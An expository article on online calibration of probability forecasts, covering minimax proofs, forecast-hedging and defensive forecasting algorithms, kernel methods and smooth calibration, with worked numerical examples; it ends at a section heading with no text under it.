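Hart found a short proof in 1995. It starts with an easier game, in which the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy. The game lasts $T$ days, and the forecaster must choose each forecast from $N$ evenly spaced values. With $N=10$, these are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95.

The rainmaker's strategy may itself be random, but a forecaster who knows it can work out the true chance of rain each evening and state the nearest allowed forecast. Calibration error then has two sources. Rounding contributes at most $1/(2N)$ a day. Luck contributes the rest, because even when the chance is exactly right, the number of wet days in a group of $n$ days typically differs from its expected value by up to $\tfrac12\sqrt n$. The sum of these deviations is largest when all $N$ groups have the same size, $T/N$. The expected total error is therefore at most

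$$\frac{T}{2N}+\frac12\sqrt{NT}.$$

The last step drops the assumption that the forecaster knows the strategy. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, if a player who knows the opponent's strategy can always keep the expected loss below some level, then a single random strategy keeps it below that level against every opponent. Hart points out that going from a separate response for each case to one response for all cases is usually a fallacy. For example, the fact that every child has a mother doesn't imply that one person is the mother of all children. The theorem makes this reasoning valid for games in which both players may randomize and each has finitely many plans to choose from. The players in the calibration game have finitely many plans because the numbers of days and allowed forecasts are finite.

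With $T=N^3$, the two parts of the bound are equal, and the average error is at most $1/N$. So 1,000 days are enough for an average error of 0.1, and a million days for 0.01.

The proof doesn't give a usable method. A deterministic plan for ten days must specify a forecast for each of the 1,023 weather histories that could precede one. With ten allowed forecasts, there are $10^{1023}$ such plans, and the minimax theorem guarantees only that some random choice among them works.

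### An algorithm that balances past errors

A much simpler method appears in Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. The allowed forecasts are $0, 1/N, 2/N,\dots,1$. For each one, the forecaster keeps track of its *error*, which is the share of wet days among the days with that forecast, minus the forecast. Forecasts that the forecaster has never used have an error of zero. Each evening the forecaster follows two rules:

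1. If some allowed forecast has an error of zero, state it.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts such that the lower one has a positive error and the upper one a negative error. Choose between them at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their errors.

Such a pair always exists when the second rule applies. The error of the forecast 0 can't be negative and the error of the forecast 1 can't be positive, so the sign must change somewhere in between.

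Suppose the forecaster has used 0.6 on 20 days, of which 14 were wet, and 0.7 on 20 days, of which 10 were wet. Their errors are +0.1 and −0.2, so the forecaster states 0.6 with probability 2/3 and 0.7 with probability 1/3. To see why this works, square each forecast's error, multiply it by the number of days with that forecast, and add up the results. These two forecasts contribute 0.2 and 0.8. The table shows how much tomorrow would change the total:

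| Forecast | Probability | Change if wet | Change if dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2/3 | +0.074 | −0.107 |
| 0.7 | 1/3 | −0.148 | +0.252 |
| Average | | +0.000 | +0.013 |

The rainmaker could raise the total by 0.252 if it knew the forecast would be 0.7. Without seeing the draw, it can raise the total by only 0.013 on average.

The general proof uses the same balance. Let $c$ be the forecast drawn, $e$ its past error, and $m$ the midpoint of the two neighbours. Apart from a correction that shrinks as $c$ gets more use, the total changes by

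$$2e(y-c)-e^2.$$

The probabilities make the average of $e$ zero, so replacing $y$ by any fixed number doesn't change the average of $e(y-c)$. We use $m$, which removes the weather from the calculation and is always within $1/(2N)$ of $c$. The expected change is therefore at most the average of $|e|/N-e^2$, which can't exceed $1/(4N^2)$. The sum of the corrections grows only like the logarithm of the number of days. In the long run, the expected average calibration error is at most $1/(2N)$, or 0.05 for forecasts in tenths. No method restricted to these forecasts can guarantee a smaller error, because if the true chance of rain is 0.05 every day, every allowed forecast is off by at least 0.05.

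The forecaster cannot replace the random choice with the average of the two forecasts, which is 0.633 in the example. As Mannor and Stoltz (2010) explain in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*, this would make the forecaster deterministic, and no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence. A forecast of 0.633 would have its own record and do nothing to balance the records of 0.6 and 0.7.

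The work per day is small, since the forecaster can find a change of sign by repeatedly halving the range. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gave an earlier algorithm whose running time also grows only like the logarithm of the accuracy required. The algorithm is derived from a 1956 theorem of David Blackwell about games whose payoffs are lists of numbers. If a player who knows the opponent's move in advance could always get a payoff inside some convex target set, then a player without that knowledge can still bring the average payoff into the set over many rounds. For calibration, the list has an entry for each allowed forecast, and the target set contains the lists of small errors. The paper also proves that any algorithm for Blackwell's problem can be converted into one that achieves low regret, and vice versa.

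### How fast the error can shrink

Hart's bound on the total error is smallest when $N$ is about $T^{1/3}$, and the bound then grows like $T^{2/3}$. The exponent comes from a trade-off, because allowing more forecast values reduces the error from rounding but leaves fewer days in each group, which increases the error from luck. Hart shows that rounding cannot achieve a smaller exponent. If the rainmaker draws the true chance of rain evenly from all values between 0 and 1, all $N$ groups fill up equally, and an average error of $1/N$ requires about $N^2$ days in each group, or $N^3$ days in total.

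No forecaster can guarantee a total error that grows slower than $T^{1/2}$, because fair coin tosses alone produce an error of that order. In 2021, Qiao and Valiant proved a stronger limit. As Hart reports, the average error can't shrink faster than about $T^{-0.472}$, so the total must grow at least as fast as about $T^{0.528}$.

The upper bound of $T^{2/3}$ stood for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues lowered it to $O(T^{2/3-\eta})$ for some positive constant $\eta$ whose value they didn't give. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, proved the first explicit exponent below 2/3, a bound of $O(T^{0.662942288})$. Here are the bounds for a million days, leaving out constant factors:

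| Bound on total error | Growth | Value at $T=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Upper, Foster and Vohra | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Upper, Dai and Fishelson | $T^{0.662942288}$ | 9,498 |
| Lower, Qiao and Valiant | $T^{0.528}$ | 1,472 |
| Lower, from coin tosses | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |

The improvement is small in practice, but it shows that 2/3 isn't the limit. The new idea is to make rounding errors cancel. At one stage of Hart's proof, the forecaster knows the true chance of rain. If the chance is 0.64 and the forecaster states 0.6, the days with a forecast of 0.6 will tend to include too many wet ones. When the chance is 0.57 on a later day, the forecaster can state 0.6 again to reduce the excess.

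Dagan and colleagues studied this bookkeeping with a board game adapted from one that Qiao and Valiant invented for their lower bound. The board is a row of cells, each standing for a narrow range of probabilities. One player, the pointer, picks an empty cell, much as the rainmaker picks a chance of rain. The other player, the labeler, puts a plus or a minus in it. A plus means the forecaster rounds down in this range and builds up a surplus of wet days, and a minus means it rounds up and builds up a shortage. Before placing the sign, the labeler may erase any pluses to the right of the chosen cell and any minuses to the left, because the forecaster can use a chance of rain in that cell to cancel those errors. The labeler tries to end with as few signs as possible.

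Suppose the labeler can keep the number of signs down to order $n^{\alpha}t^{\beta}$ on a board with $n$ cells after $t$ rounds, and let $\varepsilon=1-\alpha-\beta$. Dai and Fishelson prove that if $\varepsilon$ is positive, some forecaster has an expected total calibration error of

$$O\!\left(T^{\frac{2+\varepsilon}{3+2\varepsilon}}\right).$$

Their labeling strategy has $\alpha=0.0082540892$ and $\beta=0.9574603467$, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.034. At $\varepsilon=0$ the formula gives the old exponent of 2/3. Since $\varepsilon$ is always below 1, no labeling strategy can bring the exponent from this formula down to 3/5, so closing the gap to the lower bound may take a different idea.

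Like Hart's proof, this one ends with the minimax theorem and doesn't produce an efficient algorithm. Dai and Fishelson credit Zhang (2026) with a forecaster that runs in polynomial time and beats the exponent 2/3 by an unspecified amount.

### Many cities or many kinds of weather

The number of days required grows quickly when forecasts cover more than one yes-or-no event. Mannor and Stoltz prove a bound for events with $A$ possible outcomes, again using a grid of allowed forecasts. By their bound, reaching an average error of $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(A+1)}$ days. For two outcomes this is $1/\varepsilon^3$. For ten outcomes and an error of 0.1, it is about $10^{11}$ days, leaving out constants. Forecasting rain in $d$ cities at once is just as hard with a grid, because the grid needs about $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ points to cover all the combinations of probabilities.

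Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, give an algorithm that needs $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ days without using the grid, both for $d$ cities and for a single event with $d$ outcomes. For a fixed accuracy, doubling the number of cities multiplies this bound by a constant, whereas it roughly squares the bound for the grid. For a single event, the best earlier bound was $d^{O(\varepsilon^{-2}\log(1/\varepsilon))}$.

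Every evening the algorithm averages all past outcomes, giving the most recent one a weight of 1, the one before it 1/3, then 1/5, 1/7 and so on, and adds this average to a list. It then draws its next forecast at random from the list, favoring recent entries by the same weights. Suppose the first three days are wet, dry and wet, with wet counted as 1 and dry as 0. The list then contains 1, 0.25 and 0.783, and the forecast for the fourth day is 0.783 with probability 0.65, 0.25 with probability 0.22, and 1 with probability 0.13.

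Fishelson and Mohri's main theorem applies to a forecaster that announces a probability for each forecast on a list. The opponent sees these probabilities before choosing the outcome, and each forecast counts in proportion to its probability, whether or not it is drawn. Fishelson and Mohri also show that the same bounds hold in expectation when only the forecasts drawn at random are counted.

With $d$ fixed, however, halving the permitted error roughly squares the number of days in their bound. For a single yes-or-no event, halving the error in Hart's bound multiplies the number of days by only eight, so the older methods remain better in that case.

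### Calibrated but useless

Suppose wet days (1) and dry days (0) alternate. A forecaster who states 1 for each wet day and 0 for each dry day is perfectly calibrated. So is a forecaster who always states 0.5, over any even number of days. Foster and Hart (2023) use this example to show that calibration is a weak requirement. The average Brier score is 0 for the alternating forecaster and 0.25 for the constant one, which someone who knows nothing about the weather could match.

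A good calibration record is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster can guarantee calibration without understanding anything about the weather. Foster and Hart say their method should be called "backcasting", since it only repairs the past record. They add that we shouldn't be surprised when real forecasters are calibrated. For example, the website FiveThirtyEight gave a 10% chance to 107,962 events up to June 2019, and 9% of them happened.

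One remedy is to check calibration on parts of the record as well as the whole. On odd-numbered days, for example, the constant forecaster states 0.5 but it always rains. Dawid had a similar check in mind for Laplace's rule, whose forecasts converge whenever the overall share of wet days does. The rule is then calibrated on the whole record, even if rain tends to follow rain. In that case, checking only the days after wet days shows that its forecasts are too low.

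A *checking rule* selects the days to check, using only what is known beforehand. With a short list of rules based on dates and past weather, we can group the days by which rules select them and run a separate copy of the balancing algorithm on each group. In the alternating example, one copy handles odd-numbered days and another handles even-numbered days. It rains on every odd-numbered day, so with forecasts in tenths, the odd-day copy tries each forecast below 1 at most once and then forecasts 1 forever. Similarly, the even-day copy settles on 0. Calibration on both sets of days therefore requires the forecaster to find the pattern.

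This construction soon needs too much data, because ten rules can divide the days into 1,024 groups and each copy learns only from its own group. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003) prove in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* that a randomized forecaster can satisfy any countable collection of rules at once. Someone still has to think of the rules in advance. Even a forecaster who satisfies a thousand rules may forecast 0.5 every day if none of those rules separates odd days from even days.

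With enough checking rules, calibration determines the forecasts. Suppose two forecasters are calibrated, and one rule selects the days on which the first forecast exceeds the second by at least 0.1. If there are infinitely many such days, the share of wet days among them would have to match both average forecasts, which is impossible because the averages differ by at least 0.1. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, Dawid (1985) proved more generally that any two sequences of forecasts that meet his calibration criterion must agree in the long run. He proposed treating these shared values as the objective probabilities for that sequence of outcomes, relative to the information the forecasters use.

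### Passing any battery of tests

Even calibration under every checking rule does not guarantee everything that probability theory predicts. For example, the law of the iterated logarithm describes how widely the accumulated error of random outcomes should swing around zero. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a sequence can have the right frequencies in all the selected subsequences and still violate this law.

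Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, cover all such tests by treating each one as a betting strategy. A sceptic starts with \$1, bets at the odds given by the forecasts, and must never risk going into debt. If the sceptic stakes $S_t(p_t)$ dollars on rain, the sceptic's capital changes by

$$S_t(p_t)\,(y_t-p_t).$$

A negative stake is a bet against rain. The forecaster fails the test if the sceptic's capital grows without limit. For each law that random outcomes obey with probability 1, including calibration under any checking rule, some betting strategy makes the sceptic's capital grow without limit whenever the outcomes violate that law.

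As with the traders in logical induction, the forecaster can face many tests at once by combining the strategies into a single sceptic, with each strategy getting a share of the starting money. A strategy with a small share takes longer to show that something is wrong, so Vovk and Shafer warn against overstating the value of being able to combine infinitely many tests.

Each day, the sceptic reveals how the stake will depend on the forecast, and the forecaster looks for a random forecast that keeps the sceptic's expected gain close to zero whether or not it rains. Hart's argument shows that one exists. A forecaster who knew the true chance of rain could make every bet fair by stating it. The minimax theorem then implies that some random forecast keeps the expected gain close to zero even when the forecaster doesn't know that chance.

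For example, suppose the sceptic bets \$1 on rain whenever the forecast is below 1/2, and \$1 against rain otherwise. On Dawid's sequence, this strategy wins at least 50 cents a day from any deterministic forecaster. But if the forecaster announces 0.49 or 0.50 with equal probability, the sceptic gains half a cent on average, whether or not it rains.

A sceptic who gains half a cent a day eventually gets rich, so the forecaster must use pairs of forecasts that get closer and closer together. If the expected gain on day $t$ must stay below $2^{-t}$ dollars, then by day 30 the two forecasts must differ by less than two billionths. The forecaster needs this extra precision. Suppose all forecasts are whole percentages and the true chance of rain is 49.5% every day. A sceptic who bets on rain when the forecast is below 49.5% and against rain when it is above gains at least half a cent per dollar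 staked, on average, whatever the forecaster does.

With unlimited precision, Vovk and Shafer's forecaster can keep the sceptic's capital to at most $1+\varepsilon$ times that of an imaginary gambler who bets on the forecaster's random draws. If the random number generator works properly, that gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever turning \$1 into \$100. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the sceptic therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching \$101, whatever the weather.

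Vovk and Shafer also derive a version of a result that Sandroni published in 2003. It concerns tests that accept or reject a forecaster after examining a fixed number of forecasts and outcomes. If a forecaster who gives the true probabilities passes such a test at least 95% of the time, whatever process generates the weather, then some randomized forecaster who knows nothing about the process also has at least a 95% chance of passing, on every sequence of outcomes.

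All these results need randomness because the sceptic's stake can jump when the forecast changes slightly, as it does at 1/2 in the example. Vovk and Shafer question whether such a jump is reasonable. No computer could implement the jump exactly for forecasts with infinitely many digits, because it might never find out which side of 1/2 a forecast is on. If stakes must vary continuously with the forecast, as they must for the traders in logical induction, the forecaster can pass the tests without randomizing. The forecaster can also achieve calibration without randomizing if we use a smoothed measure of it, and can then publish each forecast before the outcome without giving the rainmaker an advantage.

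## Defensive forecasting

The sceptic in the previous section forces the forecaster to randomize by reversing its bet when the forecast reaches 1/2. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) studies sceptics who can't do this because their stakes must vary continuously with the forecast. Against such a sceptic, the forecaster can always find a single probability that leaves the sceptic no profit. This gives a general way to build forecasters. We choose a betting strategy that would make money from the errors we want to avoid, then forecast so that it never makes any.

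### A sceptic who cannot win

As before, the sceptic announces each day's stake on rain as a function $S_t(p)$ of the forecast and then gains $S_t(p_t)(y_t-p_t)$. The function must now be continuous. The weather may depend on $p_t$ in any way.

If $S_t(p)$ is positive for every $p$, the forecaster states 1, because a bet on rain can't make a profit at a price of \$1. If it is negative for every $p$, the forecaster states 0, because a bet against rain can't make a profit at a price of \$0. Otherwise $S_t$ is zero for some $p$, because it is continuous, and the forecaster states such a $p$. For example, if the stake is $6-10p$ dollars, the forecaster states 0.6 and there is no bet. The sceptic's capital therefore never rises, whether or not it rains.

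The earlier sceptic could win because its stake, \$1 for forecasts below 1/2 and −\$1 from 1/2 upwards, is never zero. If we replace the jump with a steep slope between 0.499 and 0.501, the stake is zero at 0.5, so the forecaster can state 0.5 and the sceptic gains nothing. On Dawid's sequence, where it rains exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, suitable defensive forecasts converge to 1/2. It still rains after every forecast slightly below 1/2 and stays dry after every other one, but neither a continuous test nor a person who reads the forecasts to a fixed number of decimal places can detect this.

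Vovk and Shafer had already constructed continuous betting strategies for several of the main laws of probability, and Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural law of probability has one. Shafer (2007), in *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting*, recommends listing the most important ways forecasts could fail, averaging the betting strategies that would profit from each failure, and forecasting against that average.

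Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the idea behind defensive forecasting to a result about infinite weather records that Levin published in 1976. A test gives each record a score that depends on the proposed distribution $P$, and the expected score under $P$ is at most 1. A score of 100 is strong evidence against $P$, because a score that high has probability at most 1/100 under $P$. Levin proved that for every test satisfying a mild continuity condition, there is a $P$ under which every record scores at most 1. For a universal test, one that is at least as sensitive as any other up to a constant factor, this $P$ is called a *neutral measure*, and every record looks random relative to it. Péter Gács later proved that no program can compute a neutral measure or even approximate one from above or below. Defensive forecasting uses a particular test instead of a universal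 one and bets one day at a time, so each forecast requires only finding a zero of a function of one variable.

### Keeping the accumulated error small

To apply this, we choose a list of *features*, numbers that may depend on the day's information $x$ and on the forecast $p$, and that vary continuously with $p$. Write $\Phi(p,x)$ for the list and keep a running total of the forecast errors, multiplied by each feature:

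$$V_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}(y_s-p_s)\,\Phi(p_s,x_s).$$

If one feature is always 1, its entry in $V_t$ is the number of wet days minus the sum of the forecasts. If another is 1 on Mondays and 0 on other days, its entry is the same difference for Mondays. The summary of past errors that we need for today's forecast is

$$S_t(p)=V_{t-1}\cdot\Phi(p,x_t),$$

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Perdomo and Recht give the forecasting rule in this form:

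1. If $S_t(1)\ge0$, state 1.
2. Otherwise, if $S_t(0)\le0$, state 0.
3. Otherwise, $S_t$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so find a zero by repeatedly halving the interval and keeping the half in which the sign changes.

Halving the interval ten times locates the zero to within 0.001. In all three cases $S_t(p_t)(y_t-p_t)$ is at most zero, up to the small error in the third.

Now compare the squared length of $V_t$ with that of $V_{t-1}$:

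$$\|V_t\|^2=\|V_{t-1}\|^2+2S_t(p_t)(y_t-p_t)+(y_t-p_t)^2\,\|\Phi(p_t,x_t)\|^2.$$

The middle term is never positive. If $M$ is the greatest length that the list of features can have, the last term is at most $M^2$. The squared length starts at zero and grows by at most $M^2$ a day, so by induction

$$\|V_T\|\le M\sqrt T.$$

The average error for each feature is therefore at most $M/\sqrt T$, on every sequence.

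The result depends heavily on the features. With only the feature that is always 1, $S_t$ is the sum of the past errors. A forecaster who starts at 1/2 copies the previous day's weather from then on, and the accumulated error is exactly 1/2 in absolute value after every day. If wet and dry days alternate, every forecast after the first is completely wrong, but the errors cancel because they alternate in sign.

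### Six days with Pattern as a feature

Let us try the features 1, $p$ and Pattern's forecast $f_t$ on the six days from the first section, starting at 0.5.

| Day | Outcome | Pattern | $S_t(p)$ | Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | $0.905+0.25p$ | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | $0.545+0.25p$ | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | $-0.185-0.75p$ | 0 | 1 |
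| 5 | 1 | 0.9 | $1.625-0.75p$ | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 | $0.625-0.75p$ | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Total | | | | | 2.94 |

Pattern's total is 0.06, so the forecaster does very badly this week. By day 3 its only error is the first forecast, which was too low. Every term in $S_3$ is therefore positive, so the forecast is 1 even though Pattern gives rain a probability of 0.1. The method doesn't specify that $f_t$ is a probability of rain, so the forecaster has to learn from its errors how to use it.

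The theorem permits all this. On any day, the forecaster's squared error minus Pattern's is

$$(p_t-y_t)^2-(f_t-y_t)^2=2(f_t-p_t)(y_t-p_t)-(p_t-f_t)^2.$$

The first term on the right sums to twice the difference between two entries of $V_T$, and the second term can only lower the regret. The three features are at most 1, so $M=\sqrt3$ and the regret to Pattern is at most $2\sqrt6\,\sqrt T\approx4.9\sqrt T$. For six days this bound is 12, twice the largest possible Brier total. The bound becomes useful only on long records. After 10,000 days it is 490, or 0.049 a day.

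In this example the forecaster does much better than the bound. If the same three-day cycle continues, its Brier total is 0.33 for days 7 to 12 and less than 0.001 for days 13 to 18, while Pattern's total for days 13 to 18 is again 0.06. By then the forecasts are roughly $1.25f_t-0.12$, limited to the range from 0 to 1, which turns Pattern's 0.9 into 1 and its 0.1 into 0. A mixture of Steady and Pattern can't produce these forecasts, because its forecasts always lie between theirs.

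A bound of $4.9\sqrt T$ is still far worse than the constant 0.35 for averaging two predictors under the Brier score, because of this choice of features. Perdomo and Recht recover the constant bound by tracking the sum of $e^{2R_i}$ over $N$ predictors, where $R_i$ is the forecaster's regret to predictor $i$ so far. The sum starts at $N$. If the forecaster chooses the forecast at which rain and dry weather would change the sum equally, the sum never rises, so the regret to each predictor is at most $\tfrac12\ln N$. Solving for this forecast gives the same formula as the aggregating algorithm, and the version for log loss gives the Bayesian mixture. The two main methods for averaging predictors are thus cases of defensive forecasting.

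### Outcomes that look drawn from the forecasts

Suppose we test a finished record by giving each day a score $g(x_t,p_t,y_t)$ and adding up the scores. For comparison, we calculate the total we would expect if each outcome were a toss of a coin with bias $p_t$. Because $y_t$ is either 0 or 1, the day's score differs from its expected value by exactly

$$\bigl(g(x_t,p_t,1)-g(x_t,p_t,0)\bigr)(y_t-p_t).$$

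If the bracket is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $v$, then the total difference is $v\cdot V_T$, which is at most $\|v\|M\sqrt T$ in size. On a long record, this test therefore can't distinguish the actual weather from coin tosses with the stated probabilities. Dwork and colleagues, who introduced this idea in 2021 for forecasts made all at once, called the property *outcome indistinguishability*. *Defensive Generation* (2026) extends defensive forecasting to outcomes richer than yes or no.

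The Brier score is one such test. Its bracket is $1-2p$, a weighted sum of the features 1 and $p$. If the six outcomes had been tosses of coins with the stated biases, the expected Brier total would have been 0.39, but the actual total was 2.94. The lemma allows a difference of up to 9.5 over six days, or about 1.6 a day, but only 0.039 a day over 10,000 days.

The lemma covers only the tests whose brackets the features can produce. The forecaster who copies yesterday's weather has only the feature 1, which is enough for a test that counts wet days but not for the Brier score. On alternating weather, the forecasts after the first day are all 0 or 1, so the expected Brier score is 0 a day and the actual score is 1. Passing a test isn't evidence that the weather is random, since the guarantee holds even when an opponent who sees each forecast chooses the weather.

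### K29 and infinitely many features

The forecasting rule never needs the features individually. If we expand $S_t(p)$, they appear only in products of today's list with the list from an earlier day. We can replace each product by a *kernel* $K$, a function that gives the product directly:

$$S_t(p)=\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}K\bigl((p,x_t),(p_s,x_s)\bigr)(y_s-p_s).$$

We can usually read $K$ as a measure of similarity. The forecaster looks for a $p$ at which the errors cancel on past days with similar information and forecasts. Since the forecaster only needs to compute the kernel, the list of features can be infinite. Vovk and colleagues call this algorithm K29 because the sceptic's strategy comes from Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers.

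Each kernel has a class of functions $h(p,x)$, with a norm $\|h\|$ that measures how complicated each function is. With $M^2$ now the largest value of $K$ between a point and itself, K29 guarantees for every function in the class that

$$\Bigl|\sum_{t=1}^{T}h(p_t,x_t)(y_t-p_t)\Bigr|\le\|h\|\,M\sqrt T.$$

If $h$ depends only on the forecast, this is a form of calibration. If $h$ depends only on the information, Vovk calls it *resolution* in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*. For example, the errors might average out on days with high air pressure. He notes that forecasts can pass both kinds of test and still fail when we check particular forecasts on particular kinds of day, so he recommends functions that depend on both the forecast and the information.

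He also improves the algorithm by adding $\tfrac12K((p,x_t),(p,x_t))(1-2p)$ to $S_t(p)$, which pulls each forecast towards 1/2. The new version, K29*, has half the error bound. It relies on the identity

$$(y-p)^2=p(1-p)+(1-2p)(y-p),$$

which holds whenever $y$ is 0 or 1. The added term cancels the last part, so the squared length of $V$ grows by at most $p_t(1-p_t)M^2$ a day, which is never more than $M^2/4$. On the six days, with the same three features as before, the forecasts become 0.5, 0.93, 0.98, 0.37, 0.82 and 0.72. The Brier total falls from 2.94 to 2.17, which is still poor.

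No forecaster can guarantee a smaller bound on the length of $V$ in terms of its own forecasts. If it rained with probability $p_t$, the expected squared length would grow by $p_t(1-p_t)\|\Phi(p_t,x_t)\|^2$. So at least one of the two outcomes makes the squared length grow by at least that much, and an opponent can choose that outcome every day.

As a result, these forecasts can have smaller accumulated errors than the true probabilities. If each day's weather is a fair coin toss, the accumulated errors of a forecaster who always states 1/2 eventually exceed any given multiple of $\sqrt T$, by the law of the iterated logarithm, but those of K29* stay within a fixed multiple. Vovk has little doubt that the true probabilities are more useful, but leaves open the question of why.

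Vovk and colleagues tried K29 on simulated data, with a kernel that treats forecasts as similar only if they are within a few hundredths of each other. On 1,000 fair coin tosses, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. Laplace's rule gives all past outcomes equal weight, so after the zeros its forecast is still about 0.25. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly, and on the way back up they paused near 0.5, where they had been for the first 1,000 steps.

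With a general kernel, each forecast takes more computation as the record grows, because the forecaster must compare each candidate forecast with every past day. On day 10,000, ten halvings take about 100,000 comparisons. If the features form a short list, the forecaster can store $V$ and ignore the individual days.

### Calibration without sharp edges

Ordinary calibration puts every distinct forecast in its own group. The corresponding function $h$ is 1 at a single forecast and 0 everywhere else, so it isn't continuous, and we already know that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated in this sense on every sequence. *Smooth calibration* uses gradual functions instead. Its error is

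$$\max_h\sum_{t=1}^{T}h(p_t)(y_t-p_t),$$

where $h$ ranges over all functions with values between −1 and 1 that never change by more than the change in $p$. Nearby forecasts therefore get nearly the same weight, and their errors can cancel.

On the six days, Pattern's errors were +0.4 at a forecast of 0.9 and −0.2 at 0.1, and their sizes add up to an ordinary calibration error of 0.6. A smooth function that is 1 at 0.9 can't be lower than 0.2 at 0.1, so the smooth error is $0.4-0.2\times0.2=0.36$.

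To handle all these functions together, Vovk uses a kernel that Craven and Wahba found in 1979:

$$K(p,p')=\tfrac12\min(p,p')^2+\tfrac12\min(1-p,1-p')^2+\tfrac56.$$

This kernel's largest value is 4/3. The squared norm of a function in its class is the square of the function's average plus the average of its squared slope. Both terms are at most 1 for the functions in the definition of smooth calibration error, so their norms are at most $\sqrt2$. K29* with this kernel therefore keeps the smooth calibration error below $0.82\sqrt T$ on every sequence, without randomizing. After 10,000 days, the error is below 82, or 0.0082 a day.

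We can also check forecasts in a narrow band, as long as its edges are gradual. For example, the band from 0.25 to 0.35 could have weights that rise from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.04 at each edge. By Vovk's bound for such bands, the weighted errors add up to at most 4,083 over a million days. If the weights add up to 100,000, the observed frequency of rain in the band is within 0.041 of the average forecast there. The bound is too loose to be useful for a band with only a few thousand forecasts.

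### Recovering ordinary calibration by rounding

A forecaster can turn smooth calibration into ordinary calibration by adding a little randomness. In Perdomo and Recht's simplified version of a method that Kakade and Foster published in 2004, the forecaster computes $p_t$ by defensive forecasting, then randomly publishes one of the two neighbouring values on a grid, with probabilities chosen so that the average is still $p_t$. If the grid has steps of 0.05, a forecast of 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2.

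This works because the probability of publishing a grid value $n/N$ is a continuous function of $p_t$. As $p_t$ increases, this probability rises linearly from 0 at the previous grid value to 1 at $n/N$, then falls linearly back to 0 at the next. The squares of these $N+1$ tent-shaped functions never add up to more than 1, so K29* keeps the length of $V_T$ below $\tfrac12\sqrt T$ when it uses them as features. The absolute values of the entries of $V_T$ therefore add up to at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{(N+1)T}$.

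The published forecasts have two further sources of error. Luck in the rounding adds at most $\sqrt{(N+1)T/2}$ on average, and the distance between $p_t$ and the published value adds at most $T/(2N)$. The expected calibration error is therefore at most

$$\frac{T}{2N}+1.21\sqrt{(N+1)T}.$$

With $N$ near $T^{1/3}$, this bound grows like $T^{2/3}$, the classical rate. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) describes the same trade-off in Foster's 1999 proof, which uses Blackwell's theorem. For a million days and a grid of hundredths, the bound is about 0.017 per day, compared with 0.01 from Hart's minimax argument.

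In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) uses smoothing to prove a more general form of Vovk and Shafer's result about sceptics whose stakes jump as the forecast changes. The forecaster finds a defensive forecast against a smoothed version of the stakes, then draws at random from nearby forecasts. The weather may depend on the defensive forecast but not on the random draw.

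### Distance to calibration

The *distance to calibration*, the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated, also avoids sudden jumps. In Ji and Gu's example, where tiny shifts to forecasts of 1/2 raise the ordinary error to half the number of days, this distance is tiny because undoing the shifts restores perfect calibration. The distance is at most the ordinary error and at least half the smooth error. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) gives a new proof that smooth error is closely related to a variant, the lower distance, in which a random mixture of forecasts may replace each forecast.

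Qiao and Zheng proved in 2024 that some forecaster keeps the expected distance to calibration at $O(\sqrt T)$, but their method requires solving a game whose size is doubly exponential in $T$. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues then found a deterministic algorithm simple enough to run by hand (*An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration*, 2024).

The algorithm keeps the record of an imaginary forecaster who can wait for the weather before choosing between two neighbouring forecasts on the grid $0,1/m,\dots,1$. For each grid value, the record contains the sum of $y-p$ over the days on which the imaginary forecaster used it. Every day has three steps:

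1. Find two neighbouring grid values such that the lower one has a sum of at least zero and the upper one a sum of at most zero. Such a pair always exists, for the same reason as in Foster and Hart's algorithm from the previous section.
2. State either of the two.
3. After the outcome, add the day to the imaginary record, at the upper value if it rained and at the lower value if it didn't.

Suppose the pair is 0.6 and 0.7, with sums of +0.4 and −0.4. If it rains, the day counts as a forecast of 0.7 and that sum rises to −0.1. If it stays dry, the day counts as a forecast of 0.6 and that sum falls to −0.2. The new error never has the same sign as the old sum, so no sum ever exceeds 1 in size, and the imaginary forecaster's total calibration error is at most $m+1$. The real forecasts differ from the imaginary ones by at most $1/m$ a day. The distance to calibration is therefore at most

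$$\frac Tm+m+1,$$

which is $2\sqrt T+1$ when $m=\sqrt T$. For 10,000 days this is 201, or about 0.02 a day. Foster and Hart's algorithm has to choose between its two neighbours at random because it aims for ordinary calibration.

### Why the square root is necessary

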